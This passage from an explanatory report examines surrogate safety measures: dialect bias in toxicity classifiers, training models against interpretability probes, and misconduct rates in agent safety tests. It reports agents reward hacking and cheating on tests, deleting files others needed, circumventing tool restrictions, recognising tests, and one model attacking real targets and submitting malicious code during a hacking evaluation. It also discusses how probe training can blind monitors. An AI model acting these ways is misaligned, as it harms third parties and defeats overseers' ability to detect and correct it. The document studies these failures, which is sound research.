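PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in what the researchers call White-Aligned English, but by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities, such as "gay" or "Muslim". They also compared tweets in African-American English with White-Aligned English equivalents. Perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English versions for the original model, and almost 400 times as high under the strongest GeDi setting they plotted. Nobody would release a model in that state, but the gap grew as detoxification got stronger for every method whose perplexity they could measure.

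Xu and colleagues also showed crowdworkers the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in each dialect, with one continuation from the original GPT-2 and one from a detoxified version. The crowdworkers found the detoxified continuations less toxic, but usually less fluent and less relevant. The loss of quality was greater for the African-American prompts. This was a small test, but it agrees with the perplexity results. Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own model. Filtering its training data made it worse at predicting text about women than about men, and particularly bad at predicting text in African-American English.

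The researchers trace the problem to the human labels. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Abusive comments often target minorities, so the names of these groups also appear unusually often in toxic training examples. A classifier learns to treat the dialect and the names as signs of toxicity, and detoxification steers the language model away from both. As a result, people who write in that dialect may get worse answers.

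The same bias can make a model look more harmful than it is. After the strictest data filtering, Welbl and colleagues still measured more toxicity with the automatic test when they used African-American tweets as prompts (22% of these prompts, against 14% of the others). Human raters gave the continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 for African-American prompts and 0.04 for the others, a difference well within the margin of error.

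### Classifier errors in recent work

Developers now use much larger models and newer classifiers, but researchers keep finding the same kinds of error. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services. In a set of long online comments where the hate is explicit, Perspective missed 21% of the hateful comments. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written set where the hate is mostly implicit, it missed 75% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. A model that replaced slurs with insinuation could therefore get a much better score without becoming less hateful.

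Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran 20,000 tweets through a public classifier trained on Jigsaw's data. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for tweets in African-American English and 0.15 for tweets in standard American English. Nobody checked how many of the tweets were abusive, so the gap doesn't prove bias. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, had two linguistics students judge 500 sentences from the web. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by filters for training data and 91.3% of those flagged by guard models, which screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. These figures probably exaggerate the usual error rate because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

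More capable classifiers help in most languages but not all. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested how well five open systems could tell hateful sentences from harmless ones with similar wording in eleven languages. The systems did worse than an individual native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Roman alphabet. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, a company that sells safety software.

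Dialect also affects the reward models that developers use to choose preferred answers. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used software to translate pairs of answers into African-American English. The 17 reward models they tested picked the better answer less often after translation, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 also scored the original answers higher than the translations, but awkward translation may partly explain this. On texts that people had written or translated, only six models significantly favoured mainstream English, while nine favoured the African-American English versions.

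A score can change even when the text stays the same. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, according to a 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. A developer who compared this year's score with last year's could have mistaken an update to the classifier for a safer model.

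### Training against a probe

Unlike these text classifiers, a probe might detect faults that the text does not reveal, such as dishonesty. But training a model to get good probe scores might stop the probe from detecting the fault without removing it. Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested this in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, using toxicity because it is easier to check than dishonesty. They used Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, before any safety training.

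The researchers prompted the model to respond to toxic online comments and labelled its replies with Detoxify, a public text classifier. They trained each probe on 500 of these replies to predict Detoxify's label from the model's activations. For preference training, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. Training then made the model more likely to write the least toxic of the five and less likely to write the most toxic, as scored by either Detoxify or a probe.

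Wehner and Fritz also tried supervised training, in which the model learned to imitate the toxic comments themselves. A developer might do something similar to teach a model the contents of unfiltered social media posts. To discourage toxicity, they added the probe's score to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}},$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ measures how badly the model predicts the comments, $p_{\text{probe}}$ is the probe's estimate of the probability of toxicity and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

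The table shows the share of replies that Detoxify labelled toxic after training, and how well old and new probes could still detect toxicity. Probe accuracy is the chance that a probe scores a random toxic reply above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Held-out probes were made before the training but not used in it. Retrained probes were fitted to the trained model's activations.

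| Training | Toxic share | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, judged by text classifier | 0.11 | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, judged by one probe | 0.14 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, judged by ten probes | 0.15 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 0.38 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, penalty from one probe | 0.35 | 0.947 | 0.973 |

Preference training cut the toxic share from 0.23 to between 0.11 and 0.15. Surprisingly, probes remained more accurate when a probe had judged the replies than when a text classifier had. Wehner and Fritz suggest that this is because the probe only selects between finished replies, and training never directly rewards a change in the activations that the probe reads. To learn which replies the probe selects, the model would need to distinguish them from the rejected ones, which would encourage it to keep the internal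 features that separate the two. A text classifier selects by the words alone, so training with one would do less to preserve those features.

This is plausible but untested. The classifier also removed slightly more toxicity, and the remaining toxic replies may have been subtler and harder for any probe to detect. Oddly, after classifier-based training, the retrained probes did worse than the old ones, even though they were trained on the new model. They may have had too few toxic examples, or the figures may be noisy.

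The penalty barely helped in supervised training, where toxicity rose from 0.22 to 0.35 with it and to 0.38 without it. Supervised training can lower the probe's score directly by shifting the model's activations. Wehner and Fritz believe that it lowered the scores of toxic and harmless replies alike, leaving their order much the same. A developer who kept the old threshold would then see fewer flags than without the penalty, even though the replies were almost as toxic. In a separate test with ten probes, making the penalty 1,000 times stronger reduced the toxic share only from 0.37 to 0.34, even with the most effective way of combining the probes.

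The experiment is too small to support fine comparisons. Wehner and Fritz ran each kind of training once and tested each model on 100 prompts. The gap between 0.11 and 0.14 is three replies, as is the gap between 0.35 and 0.38, and chance could easily produce either. Detoxify labelled the probes' training data, scored the replies in the classifier-based training and scored the final results, so there was no held-out measure of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Some of the improvement could therefore be a fall in swearing, and Wehner and Fritz reported no human ratings to check this.

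### Toxic outputs, exposure and injury

A fall in the number of toxic outputs doesn't show how many fewer people will see one. The test used by Welbl and colleagues counts a prompt as a failure if any of 25 continuations is toxic, whereas a user normally sees one reply. A failure rate of 44% is possible even if only 2.3% of continuations are toxic, since $1-(1-0.023)^{25}\approx 0.44$. Exposure also depends on what people ask. Halving the share of toxic replies to hostile comments would make little difference in a homework app, where pupils rarely write such comments, but could matter a great deal in a tool that helps people answer online abuse.

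Not everyone who sees a toxic reply is harmed by it. A novelist who asks for a villain's insults wants them, but the same words might badly hurt a teenager who had asked for advice. A polite reply can also injure someone if it contains incorrect medical information, which Welbl and colleagues note is outside the usual definitions of toxicity.

The most direct evidence of harm in these experiments concerns the raters. Welbl and colleagues asked them how the work affected their well-being, and 62% reported at some point that it was worse for them than similar tasks without toxic text. But the raters read toxic text for hours at a time, so we can't infer from their answers how one rude reply affects a chatbot user. Xu and colleagues didn't measure harm to users either, nor did Wehner and Fritz. Classifiers rated the models' output as less toxic after detoxification, and so did human raters in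 the two 2021 studies, but nobody knows how many people detoxification would have spared from harm.

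## Probe scores used to reduce false statements

False statements are a better test than toxicity of whether training on a probe's score changes a model's behaviour, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a reply is toxic but rarely about whether it gives the right date for a court ruling. Chatbots often make up names, dates and references, which developers call hallucination. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probe scores to train a model to repair its own false claims. A different model then checked its answers against the web and found fewer false claims than before. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, which are meant to show what is happening inside a model.

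Prasad and colleagues used probes because checking claims directly would have cost too much, which is the usual reason for using a surrogate. A model that looks up every claim online could have supplied the training signal, but they estimate that the search fees alone would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 steps of training. Computing the signal with probes cost about $3,800.

### How the method works

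The researchers trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. To get examples for the probes to learn from, they first had Gemma answer about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history, and told it to give plenty of specific detail. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model, then listed the factual claims in each answer and looked them up on the web. It checked each claim twice, and the researchers kept a verdict only if both checks agreed. Of about 5 million claims, Gemini labelled 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and could not settle the rest. The researchers treat unsupported claims as false, although a true claim could be labelled unsupported if it is hard to find online.

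Gemma then tried to correct or retract the 1.1 million false claims, and Gemini graded the attempts. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

The researchers used these verdicts and grades to train four probes, which they then used as follows:

1. The first probe finds the words that make up each factual claim in an answer.
2. The second estimates the probability that the claim is false. In tests on new answers, it scored a random false claim above a random true one 94% of the time.
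3. If the estimate is at least 0.7, the model sees the claim again, with a message that a grader has flagged it. The model can maintain the claim, retract it or correct it, and it writes a short passage that does so.
4. The third probe grades corrections and the fourth grades retractions. Each estimates the probability that Gemini would call the repair a success.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write repairs that get good grades. The model makes 32 attempts at each flagged claim, and training encourages the attempts that score above the average for that claim and discourages the others.

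It is easier to admit ignorance than to find the right answer, so a model rewarded equally for both might simply retract everything. The researchers therefore made retractions worth less. If $p$ is the grading probe's estimate, the rewards are roughly

$$r_{\text{correct}} = \text{clip}(p), \qquad r_{\text{retract}} = 0.65\,\text{clip}(p-\lambda),$$

where "clip" keeps a number between 0.1 and 0.95. The penalty $\lambda$ rises whenever more than 40% of the repairs are retractions. The original Gemma also checks that each repair is readable and specific. Vague repairs earn nothing and unreadable ones lose 0.2. There is no reward for maintaining a claim.

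### Why the grading probes read the original model

During training, the grading probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes each repair, never those of the model being trained.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give the mathematics behind this choice. Let $\pi_\theta(x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes the text $x$, and let $s_\theta(x)$ be the score that a probe gives the text when it reads that same model. Training to raise the average score follows the gradient

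$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[s_\theta(x)] = \mathbb{E}[s_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(x)].$$

The first term makes high-scoring texts more likely. The second changes the activations that the probe reads, so the same text gets a different score. Wehner and Fritz's supervised penalty for toxicity allowed this second kind of change. With a frozen copy, a given text always gets the same score, so the second term is zero and the model can raise its score only by writing something different.

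A developer could instead run the probe on the model being trained and leave the second term out of the calculation. Fel and colleagues point out that the model's activations would still change during training, so the same text could get a different score later. Using a frozen copy prevents this as well.

However, freezing doesn't stop the model from finding texts that the probe overrates. Prasad and colleagues tried to limit this with the readability checks and a penalty for moving too far from the original model's writing style.

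### What the 58% consists of

The researchers tested the system on 999 questions that they had not used in training, and Gemini again checked the claims online. The original model made about 17.5 false claims per answer, out of roughly 64 claims in all. With the full system the figure was 7.4, a reduction of 58%. This has three parts:

- 10 points came from the model itself. After training, it made 15.8 false claims per answer with no probes watching and no repairs.
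- 35 points came from inserting repairs into the text while the model was still writing. Answers then contained 9.6 false claims, because the model made fewer errors in the text that followed a repair.
- 13 points came from the repairs themselves. The model repaired 3.1 of the remaining false claims per answer, but also retracted or altered 0.9 true ones, which count as new errors.

The table compares versions of the system. Its figures are rounded averages per answer, calculated from the counts that Prasad and colleagues published.

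| Version | False claims in the text | Repaired | True claims spoiled | Net false claims | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – | – | 17.5 | – |
| Original model, with monitoring and repairs in the text | 13.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model, with repairs kept outside the text | 15.8 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model, with repairs in the text | 9.7 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 57% |
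| The same, choosing the best of 32 repairs | 9.6 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 58% |

The training therefore accounts for only part of the 58%. An untrained model with the same monitoring already reaches 31%, and the trained model without monitoring reaches only 10%. The third row also slightly overstates the system's performance, because it counts a claim as repaired even though the answer still contains the error. Counting claims this way is reasonable only if the user also reads the list of repairs.

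The 10 points are the best evidence that optimising a probe score made the model more truthful. The reward applied only to repairs, so training did not directly reward the model for making fewer false claims in the first place. Three training runs with different random seeds gave 15.7 to 15.9 false claims, compared with 17.5 to 17.6 for the original model. The trained model made almost exactly as many claims as before, so it had not just become vaguer. Its scores on ten standard tests barely changed, and in a blind comparison Gemini rated its answers better than the original's 51% of the time. When the researchers instead trained Gemma to imitate the graded repairs, without reinforcement learning, it made as many false claims as before.

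The 35 points have more to do with the monitoring. Goodfire's blog post about the work, *Features as Rewards*, gives two reasons why a repair might improve the rest of an answer: the model no longer builds on the original error, and seeing a correction may make it more careful. Both apply to an untrained model too, and in-text repairs reduced its false claims by about a quarter. Answers with in-text repairs also contained about 4.5 fewer claims. If the missing claims would have been false as often as the others, their absence accounts for only about one of the six false claims that the repairs prevented.

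### How good the repairs are

When the text included repairs, the probes caught 56% of the trained model's false claims, so the other 44% never reached the repair stage. The model corrected 22% of the false claims it was shown, properly retracted another 36%, and mishandled the remaining 42%.

A retraction counts as a success even if it gives the reader little information. One answer contained the false claim that the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's rail signalling business in 2005. The Commission blocked a merger of the two companies in 2019. The model's repair was a statement that it knew of no such decision in 2005 and that the user should check the source. Gemini accepted this as a correct retraction. A reader may conclude that the Commission never blocked the deal, unless they follow the advice and find the right date.

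Training also made the model abandon true claims too readily. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model kept it between 29% and 44% of the time. The trained model, choosing the best of 32 repairs, never did. This is probably because keeping a claim received no reward, even if the claim was true. The trained model therefore spoils about one true claim per answer. The 58% already accounts for this, but the number of spoiled claims would grow if a developer lowered the threshold of 0.7 to catch more errors.

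In about 3% of answers, an incorrect repair disrupted the rest of the answer. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the model first made a good correction but later wrote, incorrectly, that it had never heard of the case. From then on, it alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

### Who judged the truth, and what nobody measured

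Gemini labeled the probes' training data and also judged the final answers, so the final check is only partly a held-out measure. If Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes will learn the same mistake and the final check will not reveal it. Wehner and Fritz had a similar problem with Detoxify, the classifier they used throughout their toxicity experiment. But Gemini searched the web for each claim, so it had information the probes lacked. The researchers also checked more than 500 random examples by hand, repeating the searches themselves, although they don't give an error rate.

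The check can at least expose a bad reward. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers had Gemma grade repairs with written scores, and trained a model on those scores instead of the probes' estimates. That model made more false claims than before. Gemma's activations apparently contain better information about whether a repair is sound than its written scores do.

The number of false claims is still an intermediate measure, and the outcome is what happens to the people who read them. Prasad and colleagues did not show the answers to users, so we don't know whether anyone would have believed fewer falsehoods or made better decisions. Their count gives a wrong drug dose the same weight as a wrong publication date. The questions were also designed to draw out as many specific facts as possible, and few people ask a chatbot for 64 claims at once. Visible corrections might make some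 readers trust the whole answer less and lead others to assume that anything left uncorrected must be true, even though the probes missed 44% of the false claims.

### The dispute over training on internal signals

Some AI safety researchers think developers should not train models on interpretability signals at all. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes a 2022 warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Penalising a model whenever a detector finds bad reasoning may produce better reasoning, but it may also produce bad reasoning that the detector can't find. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this kind of training "the Most Forbidden Technique".

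The critics mainly worry about losing a held-out measure. A developer that trains only on a model's outputs can examine the model's internals to check whether the improvement is real, but one that has also trained on the internals may have no independent measure left. This matters most for faults such as deception, where a model's outputs may look fine. For false claims, Gemini could still check the answers against the web.

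Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, accepts in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that simple versions of the technique teach a model to fool the probe. He argues that running the probe on a frozen copy avoids this, and the hallucination experiment gives him some support. The researchers used the grading probes to choose among the trained model's repairs, and 55% of the chosen repairs succeeded whether the probes read the trained model or the original. The probes that flag false claims also worked about as well after training, catching 61% of false claims compared with 62% before, in answers without in-text repairs. This is less surprising, because the reward did not depend on how those probes scored the model's repairs. Prasad and colleagues say that more training might change these results.

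McGrath also suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Tools used in training must use little compute because they run constantly, but a developer could examine the model more slowly and thoroughly before release. He calls such solutions hypothetical and notes that many current tools share assumptions about how models store information. A model that learned to evade one tool might also evade others.

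*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an essay defending this research, argues that training tends to take the easiest route, so a probe doesn't have to be impossible to fool as long as behaving well is easier for the model than fooling it. The essay adds that all training optimizes an imperfect proxy, and that nobody has yet shown interpretability to be a reliable final check. One critic replied in the comments that the burden of proof is backwards, because companies will use a technique that seems to work unless someone shows that it hides the problem.

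Experimental results so far are mixed. In some experiments, including some in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a detector stopped flagging a behaviour that continued. In other experiments in that paper, the researchers kept updating the probes during training. This made a 14-billion-parameter model more honest on a test of lying under pressure, and a newly trained probe could still detect dishonesty afterwards. At least for one model of moderate size, these results count against the essay's guess that regularly retraining the probe would be especially likely to ruin later monitoring.

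Fel and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire, tested several kinds of unwanted behaviour in models with up to 32 billion parameters. They confirm that the failures the critics predict occur. But in most settings, a newly fitted probe could still detect the behaviour after training, and the original probe stayed largely reliable as long as training could not act directly on its score.

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a small student project at Stanford, had a much worse result. It used a model with 0.5 billion parameters on puzzles that ask for three or four given numbers to be combined by arithmetic to reach a target. The probe scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one 98% of the time. When the students used it to pick the best of 16 solutions, accuracy rose from 55% to 67%. But when they used its score as the reward in training,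 accuracy fell from 57% to 32% in one run and from 29% to 7% in another. The probe had learned to recognise the orderly style in which the model usually wrote correct solutions, and the model in the second run learned to produce that style with wrong arithmetic.

The two projects differ in too many ways to show why one worked and the other failed. Goodfire's model was 24 times as large, its grading probes were trained on about 630,000 graded repairs, and its reward included separate checks on the text. Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe read a copy of the model, which they updated to the latest version instead of keeping the original. The probe's average score climbed to 0.99, but they could see the collapse because a program checked every sum.

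## Misconduct rates in safety tests of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, for example by running commands, editing files and filling in web forms. It could delete files that somebody needs, or get into a computer it has no permission to use. Developers can't check with a short program what an agent will do for its users. Serious cases are rare and users may not notice them, so developers stage situations in which an agent could misbehave and count how often it does. The misconduct rate in these tests is a proxy for misconduct in real use.

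Some newer models have much lower misconduct rates than older ones. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the safety tests of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, reports a failure rate of 0.8% on one test, compared with 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. Users would see a similar fall in misconduct only if the test resembled their own work and the model behaved the same way outside tests.

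### How testers arrive at a rate

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares how often agents built on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The table gives some of the results, with those for the Claude models and Grok taken from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

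| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan keeps its test tasks private so that they stay out of training data. Developers can't train on them directly, so the tracker is closer to a held-out measure than a developer's own tests are.

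Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. An agent that cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 has an average rate of 0.8%. For a customer whose tasks all resemble that one scenario, the relevant rate is 20%.

The measured misconduct rate also depends on how closely someone checks the runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited agents on hacking exercises, where the goal is to find hidden text called a flag. The agents cheated on 37.1% of the exercises they passed, for example by looking up a published solution. Earlier, the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a well-known set of hacking exercises, and another audit had found it in 3.4% of successful runs. These audits didn't all count the same thing, so closer checking may explain only part of the difference.

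The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to read each run and flag cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time.

### Training and the situations it samples

Developers can reduce misconduct by putting a model in difficult situations during training and rewarding good behaviour. Suppose training presents situation $i$ with frequency $p_i$, and the model misbehaves in that situation at rate $m_i$. Training then pushes down

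$$\sum_i p_i m_i, \quad \text{while users experience} \quad \sum_i w_i m_i,$$

where $w_i$ is how often the situation arises in real use. If training never includes a situation, the model will improve there only if it generalises from the situations it did see. It may do so, but nothing in the training checks that it has.

For example, a developer might train a model on chat questions, although many customers use the model as an agent. In this hypothetical case, training nearly eliminates misconduct in chat but barely changes it in agent tasks. Chat questions make up 90% of the developer's test, but agent tasks account for 80% of the real opportunities to misbehave.

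| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct in chat | 10% | 1% |
| Misconduct in agent tasks | 10% | 8% |
| Rate in the developer's test | 10% | 1.7% |
| Rate in real use | 10% | 6.6% |

The test rate falls by 83% and the real rate by 34%.

Results from real models fit this explanation. In earlier tests, researchers staged scenarios in which models could resort to blackmail or corporate espionage, and many did. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but also describes agents that altered records or mislabelled a transcript in new scenarios. The new scenarios may be harder, so these results don't prove that training reduced misconduct only in the kinds of scenarios it included.

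Mythos Preview's results also vary widely between tests. It failed 0.8% of the time on the test described above, but *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that it took destructive actions 18% to 25% of the time in a test based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Opus 4.6's rate in that test was about twice as high, at 40% to 48%. The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's response and let the model continue. This may push it towards bad behaviour, so its rate in ordinary use is probably lower than 18% to 25%. But a developer who published only the 0.8% figure would give a very different impression of the model.

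Kouremetis observed something similar when he changed the instructions instead of the training. He gave 22 models 23 exercises each, first with no warning about cheating, then with a short warning, and then with a long one that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The long warning cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. The models that still cheated searched the web less often and probed the system running the test more often. Four models cheated more with a warning than without one. Chance may explain some of these increases, because with 23 exercises per model, one extra case raises a model's rate by about four percentage points.

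Agents may also behave differently when they can't complete a task legitimately. UK AISI describes a hacking exercise that was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. The agent tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert. In another AISI test, some of the instructions mistakenly put the only route to the solution off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. People often ask for things that can't be done within the rules, and a test made up only of solvable tasks would miss how an agent reacts to such requests.

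### How much of a fall could be test recognition

A model may also behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic called its "most aligned" model at the time, was also far better than earlier models at noticing tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the same collection of notes as the 0.8% figure, reports that Mythos Preview made about 30% more remarks about being tested than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently, and less to a change in how it reasons about tests.

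We can work out how common recognition would need to be to explain a fall. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which happens in a share $q$ of runs, and misbehaves at rate $m$ in the rest. Then

$$\text{test rate} = (1-q)\,m.$$

If Mythos Preview were no better than Opus 4.5 when it didn't recognise a test, $m$ would be at least 25%, and it would have to recognise at least 96.8% of the tests to get a test rate of 0.8%. Recognition could more easily account for part of the fall. For example, if the real rate fell from 25% to 5%, recognising 84% of the tests would be enough to bring the test rate down to 0.8%. The test would then show a thirtyfold fall when the rate for users had fallen only fivefold.

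A model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so counting its remarks doesn't give us $q$. UK AISI tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 tried to do so unprompted. However, when asked, every model AISI tested could reliably tell these test scenarios from records of real use. This shows that the models could recognise the tests, but not that they did so while working.

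One solution is to make tests more realistic. UK AISI extended Petri, Anthropic's testing tool, to imitate the surroundings of a coding agent working inside an AI company. Models considered that they might be in a test much less often with AISI's tool than with Petri. If a model's misconduct rate stays low as its suspicion falls, the low rate is less likely to be due to the model recognizing the test.

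The calculation above assumes that recognising a test improves behaviour. In hacking exercises, it may make behaviour worse. Attacking a simulated computer harms nobody, so a model may be more willing to attack targets it believes are simulated. An incident at AISI in July 2026 showed that this can happen in practice.

### The incident of July 2026

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one challenge in a test of how well agents could hack into a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and turned off some of the safety filters that ordinary users encounter. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project run by a developer unconnected to the test. The developer never accepted the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

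Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5. The other figures come from XenoSpectrum's account.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

The five other models may still have had a rate of several per cent, since 44 runs are too few to rule that out.

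Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in a simulation to find out why this happened. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the worst.

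A model's stated belief that a situation is simulated is therefore poor evidence that the model would behave better in a real one. Anthropic found the same when it studied some earlier incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The researchers rewrote part of a record to make it clearer that the situation was real. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but still took offensive actions.

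Järviniemi and colleagues point out that some models say they are in a simulation even when real people are using them. They advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour in such a test is harder to interpret, since the model may have been cautious only because it suspected it was being watched.

This problem affects the main evidence of improvement since July. Both organisations ran newer models through versions of the test and found far less misconduct. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models recognised the test and behaved cautiously as a result. The publicity may have made recognition more likely, since training data from after August could include accounts of the incident.

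### Incidents outside the staged tests

Anthropic has also searched for misconduct that it did not stage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of case:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
- It worked around a restriction to get data that required a fee or an access token.
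- It used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the behaviour had minimal real-world impact and was much less serious than the earlier break-ins. These cases came from Anthropic's own tests and staff, so they are only a partial guide to what happens to customers.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a larger search, which covered about 481 million transcripts (records of a model's work). An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four break-ins that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. All four took place in hacking tests from one outside supplier, which had mistakenly left the agents connected to the internet.

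Anthropic's search found four cases in 481 million transcripts, whereas Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in 9 of 43 runs at AISI. These figures don't conflict, because only 2% of the transcripts showed signs of internet access and most presumably involved no hacking. An agent with a hacking assignment, a live connection and no working solution is in a much riskier situation than one writing a spreadsheet formula. Anthropic's search is therefore weak evidence of how Claude would behave if more customers put it in the riskier situation.

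Monitoring of Mythos Preview also found low rates. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that the model circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. But a completion is a single response, and an agent may produce hundreds during one task. If a task took 200 completions, a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean that the agent broke a restriction in up to 2% of tasks. The monitoring rate would be comparable with a test rate only if both were counted per task.

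*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user complaints about agents, mostly unverified, from public websites. A language model sorted them by type and severity. It rated 79% as negligible or minor and 121 (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. It labelled 17.2% as destructive actions but only 6.0% as reward hacking, the kind of cheating that Gray Swan's test is named after. Users may notice deleted files more easily than a faked result. But if the proportions are roughly right, a developer could eliminate reward hacking and leave most of the complaints unaffected.

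The number of complaints about a model also depends on how many people use it and how many of them post about it. A safe but popular agent could attract more complaints than a dangerous one with few users. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It includes 18 incidents from METR's own tests but leaves out many of the cheating attempts found in those tests, so it shows what agents have done but not how often they do it.

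To look for a trial-level association, researchers would compare many models' misconduct rates in tests with their rates of incidents per real task. The models' users would have to be doing similar work, or the comparison would partly reflect differences in how risky their tasks were. The tracker provides test rates for 20 models. Companies that run agents have the records needed to calculate incident rates, but they would need to look for misconduct in the same way for every model.

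### The case that agents really have improved

Developers have several reasons to think that falling misconduct rates in tests reflect a real improvement. The strongest is that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models do well on tests the companies didn't design. These models took the top seven places in Gray Swan's ranking, which used tasks the companies could not have trained on directly. The companies may have trained on similar tasks, but that training would also help customers whose work resembles those tasks.

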